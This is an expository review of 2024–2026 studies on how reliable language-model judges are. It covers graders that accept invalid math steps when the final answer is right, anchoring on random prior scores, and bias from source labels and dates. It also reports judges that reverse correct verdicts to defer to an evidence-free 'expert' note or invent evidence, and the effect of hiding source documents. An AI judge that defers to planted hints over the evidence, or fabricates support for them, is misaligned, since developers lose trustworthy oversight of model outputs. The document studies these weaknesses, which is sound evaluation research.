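Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether graders accept bad mathematics when the answer is right. They took solved school and competition problems and made the reasoning invalid while keeping the correct answer. They then checked the resulting 1,001 flawed solutions by hand.

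In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The sound solution is 60 − 20 = 40, then 40 − 15 = 25. The table shows this solution with each kind of flaw. The version with a missing step is a shortened item from the test set, and the others are illustrations. The last column shows how often GPT-oss-20B, a fairly small model, rejected solutions with each flaw.

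| Flaw | What it looks like in Henry's problem | Rejected by GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | "Only 25 miles fits the structure of the trip, so the distance must be 25." | 93.7% |
| Missing premise | The question no longer mentions the 15 miles, but the solution subtracts them anyway. | 68.2% |
| Missing step | "He has 40 miles left. So he rode 25 miles between the stops." | 41.1% |
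| Shuffled steps | "40 − 15 = 25. 60 − 20 = 40." | 22.8% |

In the main test, nine models graded solutions from 0 to 3 using a rubric with six worked examples. A model passed if it gave a flawed solution less than 3. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and to no more than 2.6% of solutions with both wrong steps and a wrong answer.

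The graders did much worse when a solution had flawed steps but a correct answer. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of these solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, DeepSeek R1 to 46.3%, GPT 5 to 48.4% and the older GPT o1 to 74.8%. GPT 5.4, GPT 6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell between Gemini and DeepSeek.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions with the same rubric. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. As graders, they caught 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with correct answers, a drop of about 6 points.

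The paper stresses that people beat most of the models. However, people graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, which they found harder. People were also stricter in general, and withheld full marks from 16.9% of the sound solutions. One way to allow for strictness is to subtract the share of flawed solutions that got full marks from the share of sound ones that did:

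- People: 83.1 − 25.5 = 57.6 points
- Claude Fable 5: at least 90.5 − 16.6 = 73.9 points
- GPT 5: at most 96.6 − 48.4 = 48.2 points

By this measure, people told sound from flawed reasoning better than GPT 5 did, but worse than Claude Fable 5.

Some of the failures are also debatable. All nine models did poorly on missing steps, and people were close to chance. A teacher might accept Henry's solution, since any reader can supply the subtraction. The rubric lists "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of its six examples shows a missing step. Accepting shuffled steps is a clearer failure, because a shuffled solution scores 1 out of 3 in one of the examples.

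### How the judges excuse bad steps

The judges wrote out their own reasoning before giving a mark, and Sun and colleagues sorted what they wrote. Some judges used *independent solving*: they worked out the answer themselves and compared it with the solution's answer. (A judge with a reference answer could skip even that work.) Others used *step tracing*, which means following the solution line by line. Judges that gave full marks to a flawed solution then did so in one of two ways:

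- *Blind endorsement*: the judge misses the flaw. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value in a shuffled solution, found that they all matched and concluded that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw.
- *Forced rationalization*: the judge notices something odd and invents an excuse. DeepSeek R1 saw that Henry's solution never used the 15 miles, decided that the student must have used them "internally", and gave it a 3.

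GPT-5.4 did notice the odd order, so the paper's example doesn't fully fit its label. Another example concerns a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to show that there are 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student hadn't written. Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalization, but the solution does point out that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. Checking a number against the conditions is a legitimate way to show that it is right, so Astra's verdict has some justification.

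It is uncertain how common each pattern is. A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human labels about three quarters of the time on a sample of 100. For some commercial models it had only a summary of the judge's reasoning, and a judge's stated reasons may not have determined its mark.

Judges trained to score each step of a solution, called *process reward models*, had similar trouble. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that its training is partly responsible. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue from a given step many times, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. A strong model can recover from a gap or a muddled order, so a bad step may get a good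 score, which is then used to train the judge.

### Replacing the answer inside the model

The gap between solutions with correct and wrong answers could come from their different flaws rather than the answers themselves, since an arithmetic slip may be easier to spot than a missing step. Sun and colleagues therefore kept the steps fixed and added 1 to the answer. They tested four open-weight models, using only flawed solutions that each model had accepted. With the answer changed, the models rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of these solutions.

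Next, they changed the answer inside the model and left the text alone. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them in layer after layer. The patching experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on a solution that ends in, say, 10, and save its activations for the answer.
2. Run it on the original solution, which ends in 9.
3. During this second run, replace the activations for the 9 with the saved ones for the 10.

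The text still has a 9, but the model processes that position as if it contained a 10. Replacing the activations in every layer changed the four models' verdicts to "incorrect" in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases. Replacing them in just one selected layer did so in 14.2% to 47.2%.

Because the steps were identical, this is strong evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but weaker evidence that a correct answer stops a judge from noticing bad steps. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, so a judge can change its verdict without examining the steps more closely. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B accepted an algebra solution that consisted of empty jargon. After the patch, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted reasons don't mention the jargon. A better test would be to ask the judge to identify the faulty step, and compare how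 often it succeeds when the final answer is correct and when it is wrong.

Another result suggests that the models' activations contain information about some flaws that their verdicts don't reflect. The team trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a solution was valid. For shuffled solutions, the classifier for Qwen3-4B was right 84.1% of the time, although Qwen3-4B itself rejected only 17.2% of them. The correct answer may have led the model to accept these solutions despite the flaw, or the model may have detected the shuffled order but treated it as harmless, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done.

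Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, where it is clear what counts as valid, and looked inside only open-weight models. They suspect that the problem comes from training that rewards correct final answers, but they didn't test this. They also don't claim that a correct answer is the only cause, since the failure rate depends so much on the type of flaw.

### Broken steps and missing steps

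Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, also found that the type of flaw matters. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each, they replaced one middle step with a plausible but illogical one, for example by adding where the original subtracted, and left the rest unchanged. They tested three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

When the judges saw each solution only up to the altered step, with no final answer to rely on, they flagged 82.7% to 94.7% of the altered steps. DeepSeek flagged the most, but it also flagged 29.6% of the original, sound steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini.

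When the judges saw the whole solution, they still reported an error in 88.4% to 94.2% of the altered solutions. But they also reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of the sound ones. That isn't surprising, because a judge that wrongly flagged one step in ten would find fault with about three quarters of sound solutions with 13 steps, the median length here. The judges located the exact step in only 55.8% to 68.0% of cases, so a judge can give a flawed solution the low mark it deserves for the wrong reason.

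The judges were much more lenient about missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, the judges' average scores were between 2.91 and 3.29, while the reference scores averaged 2.17. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores after seeing the deleted steps, and no human checked the scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study also doesn't show that correct answers caused the leniency, because it never varied the answer.

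### Persuasive steps and wrong answers

Conversely, the steps influence the verdict on the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges decide whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. The table shows results for four judges on Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of those answers were correct.

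| Judge | Answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Answers accepted, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Fluent reasoning misled the weakest of these judges, while DeepSeek and Claude used it to find errors. Seeing the reasoning raised Claude's overall accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0%, but Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from about a tenth when the reasoning was hidden. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, seeing the reasoning made every judge, including the strong ones, more likely to accept the answers.

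Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when placed at the end, even though the answers stayed the same. However, the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and might do better if they could check the steps.

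An earlier study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), suggested that judges favour answers from better models. Judges saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. They usually did well when only the stronger model was right, with Llama 3.1 70B sometimes approaching 100% accuracy, but accuracy was often below 20% when only the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspected that the stronger models' writing was more convincing. They could predict 70–75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone.

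But a problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right is likely to contain a trap, which may have misled the judge too. The prediction figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common verdict would be right. The judges were large open models from 2024. They scored answers, so the study provides little evidence about how they would grade the reasoning itself.

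### When a correct answer is fair evidence

Sound reasoning usually produces correct answers, so a correct answer is some evidence of sound reasoning when a grader sees only part of a model's reasoning or can't follow it. Baron and Hershey accept a similar argument about physicians. If a rater doesn't know what the physician knew, a good outcome is some evidence that the physician had good grounds, but it stops being useful evidence once the rater has all the same information. Likewise, a correct answer doesn't make up for a gap that the grader can see in the model's reasoning.

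The strength of the evidence also depends on how easily bad reasoning could have reached the same answer. By Bayes' rule,

chance that the reasoning is sound, given a correct answer = *s* × *a* ÷ (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

where *s* is the share of outputs with sound reasoning, *a* is how often sound reasoning gives the correct answer, and *b* is how often unsound reasoning does. Suppose that *s* is 70% and *a* is 95%. The values of *b* below are also invented.

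| Kind of question | *b* | Chance that the reasoning is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is an unusual number | 5% | 98% |
| The answer is yes or no | 50% | 82% |
| The context states the answer | 90% | 71% |

In the last case, the grader learns almost nothing from the correct answer, because the chance was already 70%. Good context therefore makes a correct answer weaker evidence of good reasoning.

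When the context is false, a correct answer can be evidence of bad reasoning. Sound reasoning from the wrong bridge sheet leads to "yes", so a model that answers "no" has probably misread the sheet, ignored it or made an arithmetic mistake. A grader who rewards correct answers would give that model a higher mark than one that reasoned soundly to "yes". Examiners try to avoid this mistake by awarding marks for a sound method applied to wrong figures.

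## Prior scores, source labels and hints shown to the judge

Besides the model's answer, judges often see information the model had no part in producing, such as an earlier judge's score, a note about the author or a line from an official register. An earlier score of 2.5 attached to an answer about the bridge has no bearing on whether 18 and 5 make 23. Four studies kept the outputs fixed, varied this information and measured how much the verdicts changed. Only one also had judges grade reasoning separately, and its main results concern whether a task was completed.

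### A score drawn at random

In many products, a judge scores an output, a model revises anything below the pass mark, and a judge scores the revision, often with the earlier score still in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that earlier score affects the judge. *Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In the classic experiment, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

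The team used 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers. Eight judges scored their overall quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They saw each text alone, then with a note that it was a revision, and then with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the judges had no way of knowing it was random.

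| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares the full set of added information with none. Scores fell reliably for every judge except the last, and the last two changes in pass rate could be chance. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05 on average, and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

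It is less clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense. On one creative piece, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with nothing added, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an earlier score. The result was about the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign of a weak text. On one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27, which looks like anchoring. The earlier score always appeared with the attempt number, so the study can't separate their effects.

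A judge has some justification for using an earlier score that appears real, since a text that failed once may well be weaker than average. But the judge had the whole text, and the score supposedly described an earlier version. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that the score attached to a reference answer can shift a judge's scoring.

### A wrong label on a second look

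Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real data from a system that checks marketing messages. An older model had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and human labels showed that it was wrong about half of them. GPT-4.1 checked the messages again.

Among the 222 messages that the older model got wrong, GPT-4.1 found the right class for 48 when it saw no earlier label and for 25 when it saw the wrong one. The paper's finding that earlier labels block 48% of corrections comes from this drop. For the other 219 messages, the team made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%) when it was shown one.

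The first result is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it is reasonable to give some weight to the labels of an equally good classifier. Without labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, and the older model classified 219 correctly. Showing the older model's real labels would block corrections where they were wrong, but it might also prevent mistakes where they were right, and the team didn't test that. The second result is firmer evidence of harm, although a few of the 17 changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

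### Expert or unknown, new or old

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The team labelled each text as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 2025 or 1950, and then swapped the two labels in every pair. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the first text equally often both times.

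The table shows how many percentage points more often the judges chose the first text when it had the first label listed.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown | 18 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Model or unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

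All the shifts are in the same direction, but a 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts in a hundred. The preference for new over old answers is therefore much better supported than the paper's full ranking of expert, human, model and unknown sources. More individual verdicts may have changed, because these are net figures.

A date can be fair evidence about facts, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. That would fit the larger shifts for answers than for stories. However, stories don't go out of date, and the judges could check the answers themselves for outdated claims.

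None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead, much as the students who rated the warm and cold instructor were unaware of what had swayed them. But nobody asked the judges about the labels, and they were told only to give a short reason, after the verdict, for why the chosen text was better. Even so, a developer who relied on such explanations would miss the bias, which swapping the labels reveals.

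### An official record with gaps

An official record deserves more trust than a random score because it is usually right. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines judges that check whether a document cited in an answer is still in force. It uses internet technical standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which.

The judges saw the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document. The team had removed sentences stating that the newer document replaced the older one, so the judges usually had to infer this. In most versions, they also saw one line from a record giving the cited document's status. When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

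The team then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. A catch counted only if the judge gave the right reason. The team also checked for false alarms on 48 correct answers, each citing an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In the table, the first number is catches out of 24 and the second is false alarms out of 48.

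| What the judge saw besides the documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record: no replacement recorded | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| "In force", with a warning of gaps | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

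When Gemini was shown an "in force" line from the record, it missed 22 of the 23 outdated citations it had otherwise caught, although it could still read both documents. It still missed most of them when the line instead said that no replacement was recorded, which was literally true. With the "in force" line, the four judges missed 77 outdated citations in total and passed 75 of them without comment.

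In a later run, the team gave the judges a way to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, and no other judge used it for more than three. Apparently, Gemini had often detected the conflict in the earlier run but had no suitable way to report it.

It was reasonable to trust the record, because nothing suggested that it had gaps and trusting it prevented most of the false alarms. Labelling it as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but the false alarms returned too. The record's line about the updated documents was correct in every version, so a judge that weighed the record against the documents case by case had no reason to raise more false alarms. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges went back to relying on the documents.

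The warning's value depends on the collection. It raised GPT-5.5's catches from 33 to 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and its false alarms from 0 to 8. The extra catches outnumber the extra false alarms only if updated documents are less than 1.75 times as common as replaced ones. A more complete record would also leave fewer catches for the warning to add.

A second random set of deletions from the record also reduced catches, but the team tested the labels and warnings only on the first set. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

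### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge with tools can check claims instead of trusting them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the full log of an AI agent's work and ways to check it, such as running code, querying a database or searching the web. The judges decided whether the agent had completed its task, and automatic tests provided the correct verdict.

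Each judge first gave a verdict without any hint. It then judged the same work again after reading a note that confidently stated the opposite and claimed to come from an expert. The note contained no evidence. These are the totals over five test sets:

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% |
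| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76.3%. If the note had appeared only where Opus was right, its accuracy would have dropped to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. But every judge changed its verdict to match the note more often when its first verdict had been wrong, so the judges weren't simply copying the note. They may have been less sure of their wrong verdicts, or found something on the second look that they had missed.

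On four of the five test sets, notes claiming that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming that it had succeeded. For web research, the figures were 53% and 14%. On the fifth set, which consisted of software repairs, notes claiming success overturned more, 36% against 21%.

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three kinds:

- *Over-trust*: the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note.
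- *Under-investigation*: the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.
- *Hallucination*: the judge invents evidence or a requirement to support the note.

Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, while the other two judges' errors were more evenly spread. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the agent and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. This explanation reveals the influence, unlike those in *The Silent Judge*. Language models classified the changes, but three people who independently classified 97 of them also found mostly over-trust (73%). They found 9 cases of hallucination, compared with the models' 26.

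Being able to run tests did not protect the judges equally. On the software repairs, the note overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 37% of Opus's. Sonnet may have favoured the repairs because it had produced them. The judges also graded the agents' reasoning on three of the test sets, but no automatic test can show which of those grades were right.

### Does a warning help?

Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and similar information, and separately had it analyse the text step by step before scoring. They tested both approaches on a single summary and on the marketing messages.

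| Effect of the earlier score or label | No instruction | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: fall in score | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 219 messages: fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 7.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| 219 messages: correct verdicts changed to the wrong label | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect on the summary. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was high or low, but seeing any earlier score still lowered the new one. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.25 when it saw no earlier score and 3.82 when it saw one. With the warning, those scores rose to 4.50 and 4.04, so the gap remained. Comparing the 4.04 only with the original 4.25 would wrongly suggest that the warning had reduced the effect.

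The warning worked better on the messages, where it removed the average loss of accuracy, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It was less effective on the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong, where seeing the wrong label still cut corrections from 66 to 50 despite the warning. These results are better evidence than the summary, which is only one text, but both come from one judge. Step-by-step analysis had no clear benefit in either test.

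Brown and colleagues tested a warning, which *The Silent Judge* did not. They told Sonnet in one sentence that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion protected correct verdicts much less, and the note still overturned 16% of them.

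Brown and colleagues stress that the warning removed more of the benefit than of the harm. That is true of the percentages, but a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to lose. Suppose that 75 of its 100 verdicts are right and the note contradicts all 100:

- Without the warning: 18% of 75 − 30% of 25 = 13.5 − 7.5 = 6 fewer correct verdicts
- With the warning: 5% of 75 − 12% of 25 = 3.75 − 3 = 0.75 fewer correct verdicts

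The warning is worth having in that case, but it could do more harm than good if the notes came from a good reviewer who mostly disagreed with the judge when the judge was wrong. Brown and colleagues also knew what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote the warning, so it may work less well against other hints.

Telling a judge that information is unreliable therefore often helps, but the judge tends to discount the information even where it is right. Similarly, when DeepSeek was told in the Czech study that some facts were counterfactual, it became more lenient about real errors too.

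A warning probably helps more when the judge has good evidence to check. Gemini and GPT-5.5 could tell from the documents alone that a citation was outdated, and the warning restored nearly all their detections. Gemma was worse at this, and the warning restored few of its detections. A judge scoring a summary has no comparable fact to check and can only choose between a 4 and a 5. Shah and colleagues point out that their warning was also more specific, since it named a real defect in the record. No study varied the evidence and the wording of the warning separately.

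It is safer to leave out information that has no value, such as a random score. A reviewer's real doubt about an output may be worth passing on, but its wording matters. Brown and colleagues gave failed work to Sonnet with notes about possible kinds of error. When the notes stated that the errors were present, Sonnet reported 46% to 65% of the kinds it had not reported before, compared with 22% to 24% when the notes were only requests to check for them.

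## What a judge gains and loses when the source is hidden

Hiding a model's documents from a judge would stop them from influencing the judge's marks, but the judge needs them to check what the model wrote. Anonymous marking avoids this loss because a marker doesn't need the student's name. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the loss for judges in a preprint of October 2026. Using seven public datasets, they compared the same judges when they could see the material an output had to respect (informed) and when they could not (blind).

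### An answer that looks careful

In one example, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant fetched three passages and replied that they weren't enough to determine the cost, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply checked it three times and never found a fault. The reply was fluent and declined to guess, as a cautious assistant should when information is missing, so nothing in it distinguished it from an honest refusal. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out the range in the first one.

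To measure how much judges lose in this way, Kumar and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 read 1,100 claims and decided whether a document supported each one. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they couldn't see the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they could. Seeing the document made more difference than the choice of model. The lowest score with it was 0.19 above the highest score without it, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much to run as Gemini.

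A judge that cannot see the source cannot check whether it supports a claim, so some loss of accuracy was certain. More surprisingly, hiding the source mostly made the judge flag more sentences, whether or not they contained errors. On a set of news summaries, the judge flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones when it had the article, compared with 93% and 80% when it did not. A developer who hides the source to protect sound outputs from unfair marks could therefore end up with more unfair marks.

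### How the complaints were counted

When a judge described errors in its own words, Kumar and colleagues mainly used a small language model to decide whether each complaint referred to an error that human annotators had marked. They also tried a stricter rule based on overlap between the marked error and the text the judge had quoted.

The measured benefit of seeing the source depends on how a judge's findings are matched to the marked errors. Of 562 marked errors in answers based on documents, the blind judge found 65% and the informed judge 91% when the small model did the matching. Under the stricter rule, they found 95% and 92%, so the benefit disappeared. That rule overstates how many errors blind judges find, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with any error in it. A second language model agreed with over 90% of the small model's matches on this dataset, but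 no person checked them.

The figures for the 1,100 claims avoid the problem because each verdict could be compared directly with a human label. The revision experiments described below also avoid it. Both sets of results are more reliable than those for news summaries and wrong documents, which depend on the matching.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the relevant tests. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the criterion they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions derived from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, failed. The main contrasts between blind and informed judges held. However, the predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the team wrote them.

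### Wrong, surplus and trimmed documents

If a developer doesn't want to show a judge the model's own documents, the worst substitute is a plausible document that the model never had. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, of the same type and length, and compared the results with those from giving it no source and from giving it the right one.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
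|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

The complaint counts are high partly because they include anything the judge flagged in any of three runs. The wrong source seems to have increased the number of errors found only because the judge flagged more text, some of which happened to contain errors. A developer could cause the same problem by accident, for example by letting the judge run its own search and retrieve different passages from the ones the model had.

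Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right document was included with them. The share of errors found fell from 92% with no irrelevant documents to 90% with 2, 89% with 5 and 87% with 10.

The judge also needed little of the right source. In a test on 166 answers, the team gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, though false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Giving it everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false complaints. With the full source, numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint lowered false complaints to 2.88 per error-free answer.

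Trimming the source could therefore partially blind the judge. A judge needs the line that gives the bridge's weight limit, but not the authority's stamp or the tidy layout. This study did not test whether trimming reduces a halo effect, and a program that selects the lines could drop one that matters, such as a lower limit in wet weather. Rewording the source may be riskier than cutting it. When the judge first had to restate long documents in its own words, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful.

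### A reference beside the source

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test item, so it is tempting to use that in place of the documents. Kumar and colleagues could test this substitution because the news dataset included a correct, human-written summary of every article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary it was checking | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
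|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary didn't help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article removed about three quarters of the improvement the article had produced. Two good summaries of the same article can select different facts. If one mentions what a new bridge cost and the reference doesn't, a judge that relies on the reference will mark the cost as unsupported, even though the article states it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge favoured the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, but two further runs reproduced it.

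Programs that score translations have a similar weakness. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) kept 6,902 good translations fixed and changed only the source or the reference. COMET, a widely used scoring program, gave the translations an average of 0.88 with the original source and reference. An unrelated source lowered the average only to 0.84, but an unrelated reference lowered it to 0.45, although each translation still matched its source. Two other programs made more use of the source, and one of them weighted source and reference about equally for translations out of English. A 2016 study found that a reference biased human assessors, but a 2017 re-examination found no significant effect.

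A reference helps a judge grade questions with a single right answer. Kumar and colleagues' judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on these with the reference alone, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of the gain is almost automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to pass. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% with the reference and 85% with the knowledge.

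Other studies also report that references help judges on open-ended tasks. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge comparing complete texts agreed with people's preferences 92% of the time with a reference and 56% without one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that 11 open-source judges had an average accuracy of 79.1% with references and 72.3% without. These results don't contradict the news experiment, because the judges had a different task. A good example can show a judge what quality looks like, but not whether an article supports a sentence.

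Reference answers can also make judges look better than they are. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement fell from 0.77 with the reference answer to 0.47 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may have marked less accurately without it, but judges that rely on the same reference answer will agree even where it misleads them.

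The main danger is that a judge will mark down a correct answer because the reference omits it. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) looked at 26 such answers to factual questions. Judges with only the references gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Matches with a reference were seldom wrong, so Feng and colleagues trust a match and consult the facts only when there isn't one. Using several references also partly helps. In *MORQA* (2025), which covers medical questions, this generally raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points, though not consistently on a set of questions about skin conditions.

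Gain and colleagues propose that a judge assess a translation against its source before seeing the reference. They haven't tested this, but it would at least keep the reference from influencing the first assessment.

### Judges that supply their own reference

Kumar and colleagues expected a judge that saw neither the documents nor the reference to do worse if it couldn't see the question either. Instead, hiding the question raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790 and reduced the share of correct answers it flagged from 54% to 20%. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts were also worded differently, which could account for some of the change.

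*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and use that answer as a reference. This helped when the judge's answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge graded worse and was liable to penalize correct answers.

Hiding the source from the judge may therefore replace one bias with another. If a model accurately copies a wrong drug dose from the sheet it was given, a judge that can't see the sheet can only compare that dose with the one it learned in training, and can't find out where the model's figure came from.

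### Blaming an agent for its notes

Hiding the source also makes the attribution error harder to avoid. In the HaluEval test described at the start, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered over 90% of questions correctly with all the supporting material, but only about 20% with material for another question. A judge who saw only the wrong answers could not tell a poor model from a capable one given the wrong material.

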